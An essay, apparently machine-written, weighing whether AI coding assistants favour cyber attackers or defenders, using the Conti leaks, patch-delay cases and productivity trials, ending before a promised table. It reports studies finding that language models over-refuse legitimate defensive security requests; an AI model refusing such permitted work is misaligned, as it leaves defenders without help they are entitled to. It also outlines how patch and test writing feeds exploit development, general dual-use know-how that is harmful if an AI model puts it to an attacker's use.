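# Does general AI coding assistance help cyber attackers or defenders more?

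## What the question asks

A general coding assistant is an AI tool that writes, explains, tests and changes computer code of any kind. Some assistants complete a line as a programmer types. Others, known as coding agents, carry out multi-step tasks, running commands and tests as they go. Companies sell these tools to make programmers faster, and programmers work on both sides of computer security, some breaking into systems and others building and protecting them. It is hard to say which side benefits more, partly because much of the help looks the same for both.

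Suppose a user asks for a script that collects a few settings from several thousand configuration files (the text files that set how a server or program behaves) into a table. A system administrator might use the table to prepare for a security review by finding machines that still accept an outdated login method. An intruder who has copied the same files from a company's network might use it to find the same machines. The two users' requests, finished scripts and follow-up questions can all be identical. Asking what the script is for helps little, since the intruder can give the administrator's answer.

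Requests that mention attacks openly are not much easier to sort. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Language models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security-sensitive terms. A student who asks how an intruder's foothold survives a restart, for example, uses the same words an intruder would. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging a request by its technical substance instead of its stated intent, and weighing the risk of helping an attack against the benefit to defense. This can separate a request for a working break-in tool from a request to explain one, but not the administrator's table from the intruder's, because their substance is the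 same.

### Attackers, defenders and their tools

An attacker here is anyone who tries to get into, damage or steal from computer systems without permission, from a lone criminal to a state. A defender is anyone whose work keeps systems safe. Much of the contest between them involves vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its setup that let people do things they should not be able to do. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes one.

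Remediation covers everything from learning of a flaw to having a working fix installed everywhere. Besides writing the patch, defenders must test it heavily, resolve conflicts with other software that depends on the changed part, roll it out, and check afterward that it works, according to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that hospital systems take 471 days on average to deploy a fix.

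Attacks also run in stages. The attackers gather information about the target, prepare malware or an exploit, deliver it, use it to gain entry, and install something that keeps their access open. They then direct the compromised machine from outside, which specialists call command and control, until they achieve their goal, such as stealing data or locking it for ransom. Some stages involve little programming. The table of configuration settings would come in after entry, when an intruder sorts through the collected information and decides where to go next.

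Software developers count as defenders under this definition. Lohn (2025) takes the same view in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Developers take part in defense when they follow secure practices, test their code and issue patches, and an organization under attack often relies on several outside companies for protection. If only security staff counted, the comparison would leave out much of what a coding assistant does for defense, such as helping a programmer fix a flaw before release. Counting developers also means counting the vulnerabilities they write, which a coding assistant may lead them to produce faster.

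General coding assistants differ from security-specific tools, whose purpose is to find, exploit or fix security flaws, or to detect intrusions, but the two overlap. A programmer who asks a general assistant why a program crashes on very long inputs may be fixing a vulnerability without knowing it, and makers of security tools often start from general models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which teams gave AI systems access to conventional security tools. One system found, without human help, 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted in real software. A coding agent that can run commands is fairly similar to such a system. So evidence about security-specific tools also bears on general assistants, but less strongly, because security-specific tools usually include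 extra software, data or expert instructions that an ordinary user of a coding assistant does not have.

### The offense-defense balance

The language of "who gains more" comes from the study of war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described an offense-defense balance between states. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an opponent's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. One test is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. If it can spend less, states can make themselves safe without frightening their neighbors, and war becomes less likely. A common rule of thumb for land war is that an invader needs three times the defender's force.

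Lohn notes that many people believe cyber operations favor the offense, though scholars have debated this for decades without agreeing. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argued that this belief lacks a clear definition of the offense-defense balance. She defined the balance as the benefit of offense less its cost, relative to the benefit of defense less its cost. She applied this definition to Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment machinery. She estimated that Stuxnet cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and delayed the Iranian program by less than three months. But both sides valued the program at far more than they spent, so the attack may still have looked worthwhile. She concluded that the balance makes sense only for particular operations with particular goals, between particular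 adversaries. Lohn reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that the balance can refer to money, damage, the power to threaten, or inconvenience (such as having to remember thirty passwords), and these need not change together.

People often answer the question of who has the advantage now with evidence about which way a tool shifts it, or the reverse. The difference is easiest to see in numbers, which are invented here. Say that in some kind of attack each dollar the attackers spend offsets three dollars of defense. Now both sides get a coding assistant. It doubles what the attackers achieve per dollar and triples what the defenders achieve. The new ratio is the old one times the attackers' gain over the defenders' gain:

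3 × (2 ÷ 3) = 2

The question is about the differential benefit of coding assistants, meaning how much more they raise one side's output per unit of cost than the other's. Attackers could still be ahead two to one after a tool had helped defenders more. Lohn also considers only how the balance shifts, not who is ahead today, on the ground that policy should push it toward defense wherever it now stands.

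Results about how attackers and defenders currently compare can therefore mislead. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) put AI attackers against AI defenders in live competitions that also scored teams on keeping their services running, and found the two sides nearly even. The paper presents this as a counterpoint to claims that AI favors attackers. The result does show that attackers with AI need not overwhelm defenders with AI, at least in a contest. But it doesn't measure how AI changed the balance, because the same contest without AI might have been closer or more lopsided.

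The answer may also differ from one attacker or defender to the next. Lohn's attackers include states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, thrill seekers and insiders. The defenders include national governments, infrastructure operators, large and small organizations, and individuals. An intelligence service already employs good programmers, and an assistant saves them time. A thrill seeker who has relied on other people's tools might gain a new ability, though Bengio and colleagues found it unclear whether AI had yet enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own skill.

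Concern about defenders focuses on the weakest. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes "trailing-edge" organizations, which have few resources and old systems, and which face stronger attackers but cannot absorb AI defenses. It extends the argument to whole countries. Guo and colleagues likewise expect little short-term benefit for defenders with small budgets, since someone still has to install the fixes. Lohn thinks a better outcome is possible. If expert-level AI became widely available, a small organization could configure its systems as well as the best-defended company does, and might even become the harder target because it has fewer systems to attack. Lohn seems right about configuration, but the outcome depends on the small organization having someone with the time and authority to let the AI make changes.

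### Why the same skill can be worth different amounts

The main reason to expect no winner is that both sides use the same skills. Guo and colleagues list nine of these shared skills, which they call equivalence classes, meaning capabilities for which progress on defense also benefits attackers. For example, someone who can find vulnerabilities in their own software can also find them in other people's. Working out the root cause of a crash helps a defender repair a flaw and an attacker exploit it. Reverse engineering, which means recovering how a program works without its source code, helps analysts who study malware and thieves who want the source code.

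For general coding assistants, the most important overlap between defense and attack is that the ability to write patches and tests also helps in making malware and exploits. To write a patch, a person or a model has to understand how the faulty code behaves and under what conditions it fails. A good test for the patch must trigger the flaw in the old version, or it would not show that the new version is safe. Together, that understanding and the test supply much of an exploit. Automated configuration has a similar overlap, since an agent that can install patches across many machines could also install malware across them. None of this requires a security product, because fixing bugs and writing tests are among the most ordinary things a coding assistant does.

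This is a convincing description of the skills, but either side could still gain much more than the other from dual-use tools. One reason is that the skills overlap only in part. Lohn warns against overstating the similarity, since only defenders rewrite old code in a memory-safe language, one whose design rules out a large family of common flaws, and only attackers build infrastructure to hide who is behind an attack. Coding assistants help with both jobs, but how much they help with each depends on how much of the job is code, which the list of equivalence classes doesn't cover.

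A defender also usually has the source code, can run the whole system and may find a flaw before the software ships. Attackers often have to work from outside, and Bengio and colleagues caution that AI results on source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. This advantage mostly disappears with open-source software. But an attacker can use a working exploit the same day, while a defender with a working patch still has to test and deploy it.

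A thought experiment by Lohn shows that the outcome can depend heavily on whether different AI systems tend to find the same flaws, even when their skill is held fixed. A strong defensive AI finds and closes a million possible ways in, while a much weaker attacking AI finds a thousand. If both draw at random from a large pool, some of the thousand probably lie outside the million, and the attacker needs only one. If the stronger system instead finds everything the weaker one finds and more, the attacker gets nothing until its AI is as good as the defender's. The same question of overlap underlies Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's formal model of what happens to the balance as both sides invest more.

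### Two attempts at an overall answer

Lohn has made the most systematic attempt to cover the whole domain. He reviewed the literature on cyber conflict and collected nine existing arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The rows below are not matched pairs.

| Arguments for offensive advantage | Arguments for defensive advantage |
|---|---|
| Attackers need only one success | Attackers must get through every defense |
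| Attackers choose whom to strike | Defenders shape the digital terrain |
| Attackers choose when to strike | Defenders can observe their networks |
| Attackers choose their goals | Defenders can provide their own computing resources |
| Targets are easy to find | There are more defenders than attackers |
| Defense requires reliability | Defense can be resilient |
| Defense has more bureaucracy | Attack takes time |
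| Many systems repeat the same weakness | Offense risks escalation |
| Many systems depend on the same component | Attackers lack legitimacy |

He added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict that Jervis and two colleagues had gathered separately. He then asked how AI would strengthen or weaken each one at several levels of ability: roughly the error-prone assistants available when he was writing in 2025, systems reliable enough to work alone, systems as good as human experts, and systems limited only by mathematics and physics. He also considered whether a few companies would control the best models or anyone could obtain them.

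The results of the eighteen arguments do not add up to a total, because even a single argument can change direction more than once as AI improves. One example is the argument that defenders shape the terrain. Even unreliable AI can help a moderately skilled administrator tighten a network, which favors defense. With expert-level AI, every organization could have an excellent set-up, but expert attackers tend to get into even well-defended targets given enough time, so the advantage could shift to attackers. It could return to defenders if AI defenders found and fixed most of the remaining flaws or moved more software onto designs with mathematical proofs of security.

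Lohn concludes that there is no single answer for the whole domain. He lists 44 ways he expects AI to change it and calls his individual judgments preliminary. According to CSET, the Georgetown research center where he works, for defenders to come out ahead, AI must reliably do the tasks that now overwhelm them, and defenders must keep up with faster discovery of flaws and use their power to slow intruders down.

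Guo and colleagues conclude that, overall, AI will probably benefit attackers more in the short term, mainly because attackers lose little when an attack fails, while defenders lose a great deal when a defense fails. They say the advantage may shift toward defenders later.

The two positions are closer than they sound, since "short term" is a condition of the kind Lohn insists on. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, provides newer evidence relevant to the forecast. The paper studies Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model for finding vulnerabilities. The firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited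 did not change. The tool plainly helped these defenders, but they had it before the public did, whereas a coding assistant on general sale reaches attackers and defenders on the same day.

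## How much of each side's work is writing code

Even when both sides get the same coding assistant at the same time, it can help one side more because writing code takes up a larger share of that side's work. A malware author may program all day, while a hospital technician who installs other companies' patches may write one short script a week, so even an excellent assistant saves the technician little time. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, can be used to calculate this difference.

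### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that when a computer divides a job among many processors, the part that has to run in sequence limits the speedup, no matter how many processors it has. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same idea to people who work with AI agents, treating the decisions that need human judgment as the sequential part.

To apply the law to coding assistants, take a job that lasts one unit of time. Coding fills a share f of it, and the assistant makes coding s times as fast. The coding then takes f/s, while everything else still takes 1 − f. The speed-up of the whole job, S, is the old time divided by the new:

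S = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

The table applies the formula to three workers. All the values of f are invented, and so is the threefold speed-up in coding.

| Worker | Coding share, f | New time if s = 3 | Speed-up if s = 3 | Speed-up if coding took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| Software vendor | 0.3 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| Hospital IT team | 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.11 |

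All three use the same tool, but the lone attacker's overall speed-up is a third larger than the vendor's and more than 50% larger than the hospital's. A better tool would not close the gap. If the vendor's assistant wrote code instantly, the vendor would work 1.43 times as fast overall, the same speed-up the attacker gets from an assistant that doubles coding speed.

But the hospital would gain more if its f were 0.6 and the attacker's were 0.1. The result depends on the real values of f, and the evidence on those is patchy.

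### Inside a ransomware group

The most complete record of how a criminal group divides its work comes from Conti, which made and used ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). In February 2022, after Conti declared support for the Russian government, a Ukrainian security researcher published about 168,000 of the group's internal chat messages.

*Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) describes a monthly budget, found in the chats, that a manager known as Mango had sent to the group's leader. It covered Mango's own area, development and infrastructure. A main team of 52 people cost $97,447, two-thirds of the pay, and 16 reverse engineers cost $23,347. Six researchers, four people who gathered public information and a new team of three together cost $25,500. Brian Krebs, who read the same logs for Krebs on Security (2022), reports that in July 2021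 Mango counted 62 employees, mostly low-level malware coders and software testers.

If everyone on the main team did nothing but code, f in Mango's area would be about 0.67, close to the lone attacker's invented 0.6. Coding assistants also explain code, so one could count the reverse engineers and researchers too, which would raise f to about 0.9. But the testers lower it, because most of their work is running files and passing on messages, although a coding agent could take over some of that. According to Krebs, they ran each build of the malware against antivirus products and reported failures to the programmers, repeating this about every four hours because Microsoft updated Windows Defender that often.

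Mango's area was also only one part of the business. Check Point Research, in *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up* (2022), identified eight kinds of staff. Besides programmers, testers and reverse engineers, Conti had system administrators, recruiters and people who disguised the malware. Intruders worked from a first foothold toward control of a victim's whole network. Other staff looked up the victim's industry and revenue so that the ransom demand would be high but realistic, and negotiators coaxed and threatened the victim through a chat site. Most of these jobs involve little programming.

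Conti's ransom splits give another estimate. Gray and colleagues examined 32 addresses that had received ransom payments in Bitcoin. Seventeen of them sent the money straight on to two recipients in exact proportions. Conti's core group, which made the software, kept between 5% and 40%, most often 20%. The rest went to an affiliate, a contractor who licensed the malware, broke into victims' systems and negotiated the ransoms. If two-thirds of a 20% share paid for coding, about 13% of the ransom went to coding.

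Pay is a crude measure of work because it also reflects risk, scarcity and bargaining power, and affiliates write some scripts themselves. Even so, the two estimates are far apart. With s = 3, an f of 0.67 gives a speed-up of 1.8, and an f of 0.13 gives 1.1. The malware shop gains more than the hypothetical software vendor, and the whole criminal business gains barely more than the hospital.

The topics of Conti's leaked chats don't settle how much of the group's work was writing code, because programmers send few messages while they work. In *Conti Inc*, Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia (2023) used machine learning to sort the chats and found five topics: business, technical matters, management, malware, and customer service and problem solving. They classed 96% of the members as all-rounders, who discussed a mixture of these. Gray and colleagues found that managers dominated the chats,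 and thought the quieter accounts probably belonged to developers or affiliates.

Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, found that a short stretch of the record quickly reveals the most active members but misses many at the edges, and that the pattern of communication passed through four distinct phases in twenty months. One month's budget is therefore a snapshot of a group that kept changing. For example, its payroll grew from 62 to 87 people in less than two weeks in July 2021.

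The logs show that poor administration cost Conti money. By Krebs's account, someone pleaded several times a week for payment of overdue bills for servers and internet addresses. Such oversights repeatedly made the group lose control of infected machines, losses that faster programming would not have prevented.

### Attackers who write little code, and attackers who write a lot

Unlike Conti, which was unusually large, many criminals don't write their own malware. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied 97,895 discussion threads on AI from cybercrime forums, dating from November 2022 to December 2025. It describes coding as a "fairly marginal" skill in cybercrime, where success depends more on logistics, administration and business sense. Most forms of cybercrime rely on ready-made scripts, templates and services. For a criminal who buys or copies the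 code, f is close to zero, even if the crime looks technical.

Hughes and colleagues also found that coding assistants mostly saved time for people who could already program, while beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts. They warn that people judge their own productivity badly and that those who use AI most effectively may have little reason to post about it. The forums also don't cover intelligence services or the more serious organized crime groups, whose work could be quite different.

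Exploit developers, by contrast, spend much of their time understanding, writing and testing code, and coding assistants help with all three. Turning a vulnerability into a working exploit takes about three weeks on average, according to a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, which Murphy and Stone (2025) cite in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. The study covered zero-day exploits, which attack vulnerabilities before the software's maker has a fix.

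How much an attacker gains from writing exploits faster depends on the rest of the operation. Suppose an intelligence service spends three weeks on an exploit and seven weeks choosing the target, getting in, moving through the network and taking what it wants. An assistant that cuts the three weeks to one shortens the operation from ten weeks to eight, a speed-up of 1.25, the same as the software vendor's. If the service instead builds exploits to stockpile or sell, nearly the whole job speeds up.

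Murphy and Stone describe an experience that suggests s can be large for some exploits. One of them used the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to build working exploits for several serious flaws within hours, but he had the published description of each flaw and the history of changes to the code, including the fix. Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw is harder, so comparing his hours with RAND's three weeks does not show how much AI sped up the work.

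### From a reported flaw to an installed patch

There is no counterpart to the Conti leak for defenders, but tracing a single patch shows which parts of their work involve coding. The steps below follow Murphy and Stone's account, and the last column is a rough judgment of whether each step is coding work.

| Step | Who does it | Is it coding? |
|---|---|---|
| Report the flaw privately | Outside researcher | Partly, if the report includes a demonstration |
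| Confirm it, judge how serious it is, find the affected versions | Vendor | Partly |
| Write and test the fix | Vendor | Yes |
| Publish the patch and a description of the flaw | Vendor | No |
| Find out which machines run an affected version and use the faulty feature | Each organization that uses the software | Partly |
| Decide how urgent it is, and whether to patch or work around it | Each organization | No |
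| Test the patch with the organization's other software | Each organization | Partly |
| Install it without disrupting work | Each organization | Partly |

The vendor does most of the coding, and does it only once. Thousands of organizations may use the software, and each has to go through the last four steps itself.

Murphy and Stone argue that the speed of producing fixes is not what holds back security for most systems. They cite Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software and normally publishes what it finds after 90 days. The team says vendors fixed 96.9% of these flaws before the deadline, counting extensions. This is good evidence about vendors under that kind of pressure, but weaker evidence about small suppliers or volunteers who maintain open-source software with no security budget.

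There is also a limit to how much coding assistance can reduce the human effort in the vendor's own coding. Liang divides the human effort of working with an agent into describing the task, breaking it up, checking the output and correcting errors. In his simulations, 30% of the decisions in a task are new to the agent. Human effort is 0.84 units per decision with an ordinary agent, and 0.36 with one that makes fewer errors and corrects most of them itself. With either agent, doubling the size of the task still roughly doubles the human effort. These results follow from Liang's assumptions, so they illustrate his argument but do not test it. Still, the assumptions fit a vendor's position well, since a developer who patches a product has to understand and approve the changes.

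Once a patch is released, delays in installing it have little to do with writing code. In 2017, the WannaCry malware infected hundreds of thousands of computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about two months before. The same year, the credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. Its staff began patching at once and within days thought they had finished, but they had missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and had taken the records of about 148 million Americans by the time Equifax noticed at the end of July.

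Murphy and Stone trace the failure to a patching process that depended on employees knowing which software ran where. An audit years earlier had recommended automated patching and a proper inventory, but the company had not carried out the recommendations. A coding assistant could have helped write an inventory tool, but the company would still have had to make the project a priority.

Suppliers add another delay. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in software that protects internet connections, had a simple fix that operators of ordinary web servers could install quickly. But many industrial control systems and network devices contained the same software, and their owners had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test the product. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, they never got the fix.

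Guo and colleagues' average delay of 471 days for hospitals measures calendar time, most of which is probably spent waiting. If a technician spent one full week of that time writing scripts, an assistant that eliminated that work would shorten the delay by 1.5%. The average also doesn't show how long a typical machine waits, because a few devices that go unpatched for years can raise it a great deal.

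The UK figure, from a government survey published in 2025 that Murphy and Stone cite, is the share of businesses (32%) with a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. Some of the others may update quickly without a policy because their software installs patches automatically. A written policy also does not guarantee prompt patching, as Equifax had a patch management policy too. The survey does show how rarely firms plan their patching. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

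AI had done little to change this when Guo and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025. They found AI advancing the automation of threat detection and security monitoring centers' work, but did not find it in wide use for remediation or for deciding which flaws to fix first. In 2026, the firms participating in Project Glasswing disclosed many more flaws but fixed them no faster, which suggests the same bottleneck.

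### Firms that were never worth attacking

The comparison so far assumes a fixed number of attacks. But Murphy and Stone argue that cheaper attacks will reach many trailing-edge organizations that criminals used to ignore, and that these organizations are badly placed to defend themselves with AI. Leading-edge organizations, such as the largest technology companies, take the risk seriously and can change their systems quickly.

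On this account, trailing-edge firms have mostly escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and concentrate on the most profitable targets. An attack makes sense to a criminal when the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost. For example, a hypothetical firm might offer a 20% chance of a $35,000 payoff, worth $7,000 on average. An attack that costs $10,000 in labor would not be worthwhile. Working 1.67 times as fast would cut the cost to about $6,000 and make the attack worthwhile, even though the firm itself hasn't changed.

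The argument depends on how much of the attacker's work is coding. If only 13% is coding in this example, the speed-up is 1.1, the cost falls to about $9,100 and the firm is still safe. So Hughes and colleagues' account, in which criminals already reuse other people's code, weakens the argument about help with coding. Murphy and Stone rely on a broader change. They expect AI to run much of the attack itself, let people without training take part, and hide the habits that investigators use to recognize attackers. They also expect it to turn published patches into exploits sooner and find vulnerable machines faster. A coding agent that can run commands may do some of this, but an assistant that only completes code does not.

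They consider several ways defenders could gain. AI can review new code before release, but most of the code in use already exists, and they report that, as of 2025, models were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. This is the part of their case most likely to become outdated. AI can also keep an inventory of machines and software, which might have revealed Equifax's forgotten application, but every company's systems differ, so each has to pay to adapt such a tool. They expect defenders to eventually have a decisive advantage in network monitoring, because defenders control the network and can see all of it.

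Trailing-edge firms also benefit without doing anything when their suppliers write safer software. With cloud services, the supplier also installs the patch, which removes most of the last four steps in the table. This may be the strongest reason to doubt that these firms will keep falling further behind, although moving an old system to the cloud is a long project.

Murphy and Stone answer two objections. The first is that criminals may avoid attacking more widely because they fear provoking governments. They reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers can't foresee the damage. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, said it had not meant to cause fuel shortages. The second objection is that a firm that spends little on security may be making a sensible choice, because a breach would cost it less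 than prevention. Murphy and Stone reply that a wave of attacks would leave too few specialists to hire, that modernizing can take years, and that much of the harm falls on customers, whose losses the firm doesn't consider.

The reply about customers is convincing, but it shows that society should want more defense, not that the firm has made a mistake. Murphy and Stone's evidence on adoption is indirect. The UK survey measures older practices such as updates and training, and a firm that neglects these might still use an AI feature that its software supplier switches on. Project Glasswing doesn't settle the question of adoption either, because Anthropic chose the firms that took part.

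### What Amdahl's law leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. In practice, people who can code faster take on work that was not worth doing before. Liang points to Gustafson's law, the standard reply to Amdahl in computing, which gives the increase in output when working time is fixed. With the same invented figures, the worker spends as many hours coding as before but produces three times as much code, so total output is (1 − f) + f × s. That is 2.2 times the old output for the lone attacker, 1.6 times for the vendor and 1.2 times for the hospital.

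These numbers are based on extra code being worth as much as existing code, which is often false. A group with three times as much malware does not have three times as many victims unless its intruders can keep up. A hospital's security team, meanwhile, might finally get a script that compares its list of machines with each new security notice. That script could take a few hours to write and be worth more than anything else the team wrote that year.

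Liang expects AI to help most with using existing knowledge and least with frontier research. Attacking known flaws in unpatched machines relies on existing knowledge, but so does installing patches, so the distinction does not clearly favor either side.

Agents also increase f, because they do work other than coding. Suppose an agent does another 30% of each job, also three times as fast. The lone attacker's f rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the speed-up from 1.67 to 2.5. The hospital's f rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and its speed-up from 1.07 to 1.36. Each saves a further fifth of the original job's time, but the attacker gains more in proportion because faster coding had already shortened the attacker's job more.

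It is unclear whether agents take over equal amounts of work on both sides. For attackers, much of the change so far has come outside coding. Guo and colleagues report increases of 135% in social engineering (tricking people into giving access or money) and 260% in voice phishing since ChatGPT came into use, though these figures can't show how much of the rise AI caused. Hughes and colleagues found the main effects in social media bots, search-engine fraud and some romance scams. For defenders, the equivalent gains would come from agents that keep inventories, test patches and watch networks.

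Some work does not get faster even when an agent can do every task in it. Liang's model covers only mental effort, and he notes that waiting and physical action take additional time. An agent might test a patch for a hospital machine, write the installation script and draft the request for downtime within an hour. The patch still can't be installed until someone with authority approves the request and there is a night when the hospital can do without the machine. Murphy and Stone's first recommendation to trailing-edge firms is to give one senior person the authority to approve such changes, because two executives at Equifax had divided that responsibility.

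## Codebase size and measured gains in productivity

The lone attacker, the software vendor and the hospital team may get different speed-ups from the same assistant because they work on different code. To write a short program from scratch, an assistant needs little more than a description of what the user wants. Changing one function in a program that hundreds of people have worked on for ten years also requires accounting for whatever depends on that function, the project's conventions, and the undocumented reasons for old choices. Programmers call new projects greenfield and established ones brownfield.

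One hypothesis is that AI coding assistance helps most with small new programs, the kind attackers mostly write, and least with large old ones, the kind defenders mostly maintain. A general assistant would then help attackers more, even if coding made up the same share of both sides' work. The trials that made this hypothesis look convincing used much weaker tools than those available now.

### Trials of the early tools

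The best-known productivity figure for coding assistants comes from a very small program. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled trial of GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested lines and whole functions as a programmer typed. The programmers had to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript as quickly as they could. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time, making them about 2.3 times as fast. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, traces how widely this figure spread, although it comes from one two-hour exercise with 95 developers, run by researchers from the company that sells the tool.

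The exercise suited the assistant unusually well because it was short, started from scratch, and had automatic tests that showed when it was done. Models had also probably seen many similar servers in training. A small script that an intruder needs for one afternoon resembles the exercise more than most professional programming does.

Gains were smaller in people's ordinary jobs. In three field experiments that Cui and colleagues ran with 4,867 developers, those with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Less experienced developers gained more. Weekly pull requests, sets of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to approve, rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. These counts can rise without more work getting done, because a developer can split one change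 into two requests.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to avoid that problem by measuring time on tasks fixed in advance. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR asked 16 developers to list work they already wanted to do on open-source projects they knew well. It then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code and were ten years old, and the developers had contributed to theirs for five years. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

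Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts who saw the study design predicted a cut of nearly 40%. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed supports Hughes and colleagues' warning about forum members' claims about their own productivity.

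Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers relied on AI too readily, knew their projects very well, worked on large and complex code, accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and knew things about the project that the AI did not use. One of the 16 developers, who maintains jsdom, wrote about his experience on domenic.me. jsdom imitates much of a web browser in just over a million lines of JavaScript. When he asked an agent for many similar tests, it ignored the style of the examples in neighboring folders, so he had to keep checking and correcting it. It also failed to coordinate changes across several repositories (where projects store their code and its history) and took too long to find the relevant files. He noted that inconsistent style would not matter much in a new or throwaway project.

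His remark and the 19% slowdown both fit the hypothesis. But the trial included no small projects for comparison, so it could not isolate the effect of size. Its developers worked on code that was large, old, strictly reviewed and very familiar to them, and any of these traits could have slowed them down. The evidence that size mattered came mainly from the developers' own reports.

### Sorting gains by the age of the project

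A Stanford research group has compared new and old projects more directly, using the private code histories of more than 100,000 engineers at over 600 companies. Panels of 10 to 15 experts rated code changes for quality, complexity and the time they would take to write. The group then built a model that imitates the panels and used it to score every change, instead of counting lines or pull requests. *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025) presents the results, with data up to the first quarter of 2025.

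The table gives the approximate productivity gains reported in AI Engineer's *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* (2025), an account of an earlier talk by Denisov-Blanch. The data come from 136 teams in 27 companies.

| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | 30–40% | 10–15% |
| Established projects | 15–20% | 0–10% |

For simple tasks, gains were about twice as large in new projects as in old ones, and complex tasks also gained more in new projects. But task difficulty mattered at least as much as project age, since simple work on an old system gained more than complex work on a new one. This weakens the link between small programs and large gains for attackers who write exploits, because an exploit can be very short and still very hard to write.

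Denisov-Blanch called the figures rough guidelines, and some teams became slower. He also expected larger gains on new personal projects than on new company projects. A lone attacker's tools are more like personal projects.

The Stanford slides also include a curve, marked as illustrative, on which the benefit of AI falls steeply as a codebase grows from a thousand lines to ten million. Readers sometimes mistake it for a measurement. Denisov-Blanch offered three reasons the curve might have this shape. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, large codebases contain more irrelevant material that can mislead it, and they have more internal dependencies and business-specific rules.

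Early tools were constrained by how much text a model could read at once, measured in tokens, which are short pieces of words or code. At roughly ten tokens a line, a 6,000-line program takes up 60,000 tokens and a million-line project ten million. Many models of early 2025 had a limit of 128,000. The slides cite a test of how well models use information in long texts, in which some models lost half their performance by 32,000 tokens. By that measure, even the 6,000-line program was too long to use well in one piece, and the million-line project was unworkable unless something first picked out the right few thousand lines.

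Gains also depend on the programming language. Denisov-Blanch reported gains of 20–25% on simple tasks in popular languages such as Python and Java, and between −5% and 5% on complex tasks in less common ones such as COBOL, which some banks and government agencies still rely on. An attacker who starts a new program can choose the language in which the assistant performs best, while someone responsible for a COBOL system has to work in COBOL or pay to replace the system.

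The research literature as a whole gives little indication of how large the productivity gains are. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants, 27 of which explicitly studied productivity. Those 27 contained 167 results, of which 63% were positive, 23% neutral and 10% negative. Results based on developers' perceptions were positive more often (71%) than those based on objective measures (55%). The review counts only the direction of results because the studies define productivity too differently for the sizes of their effects to be averaged.

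Wittig and colleagues also collected the conditions the studies used to explain their results. Three studies found that gains shrink as tasks become more complex. Five found that junior developers benefit more, while the findings for senior developers conflict. Codebase size was not among the six most common conditions, and 21 of the 44 conditions appeared only in METR's trial. The claim that large codebases reduce gains is therefore supported by fewer measurements than its popularity suggests.

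### How large attackers' programs are

The hypothesis also requires attackers' programs to be small. Malware usually spreads in compiled form, which hides the original code, so researchers depend on source code that leaked or that its authors published. In *The MalSource Dataset*, Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018) collected 456 samples from 428 malware families, dating from 1975 to 2016. They counted the lines of code in these samples and in nine ordinary open-source programs, excluding comments and blank lines. The table shows a selection from both groups.

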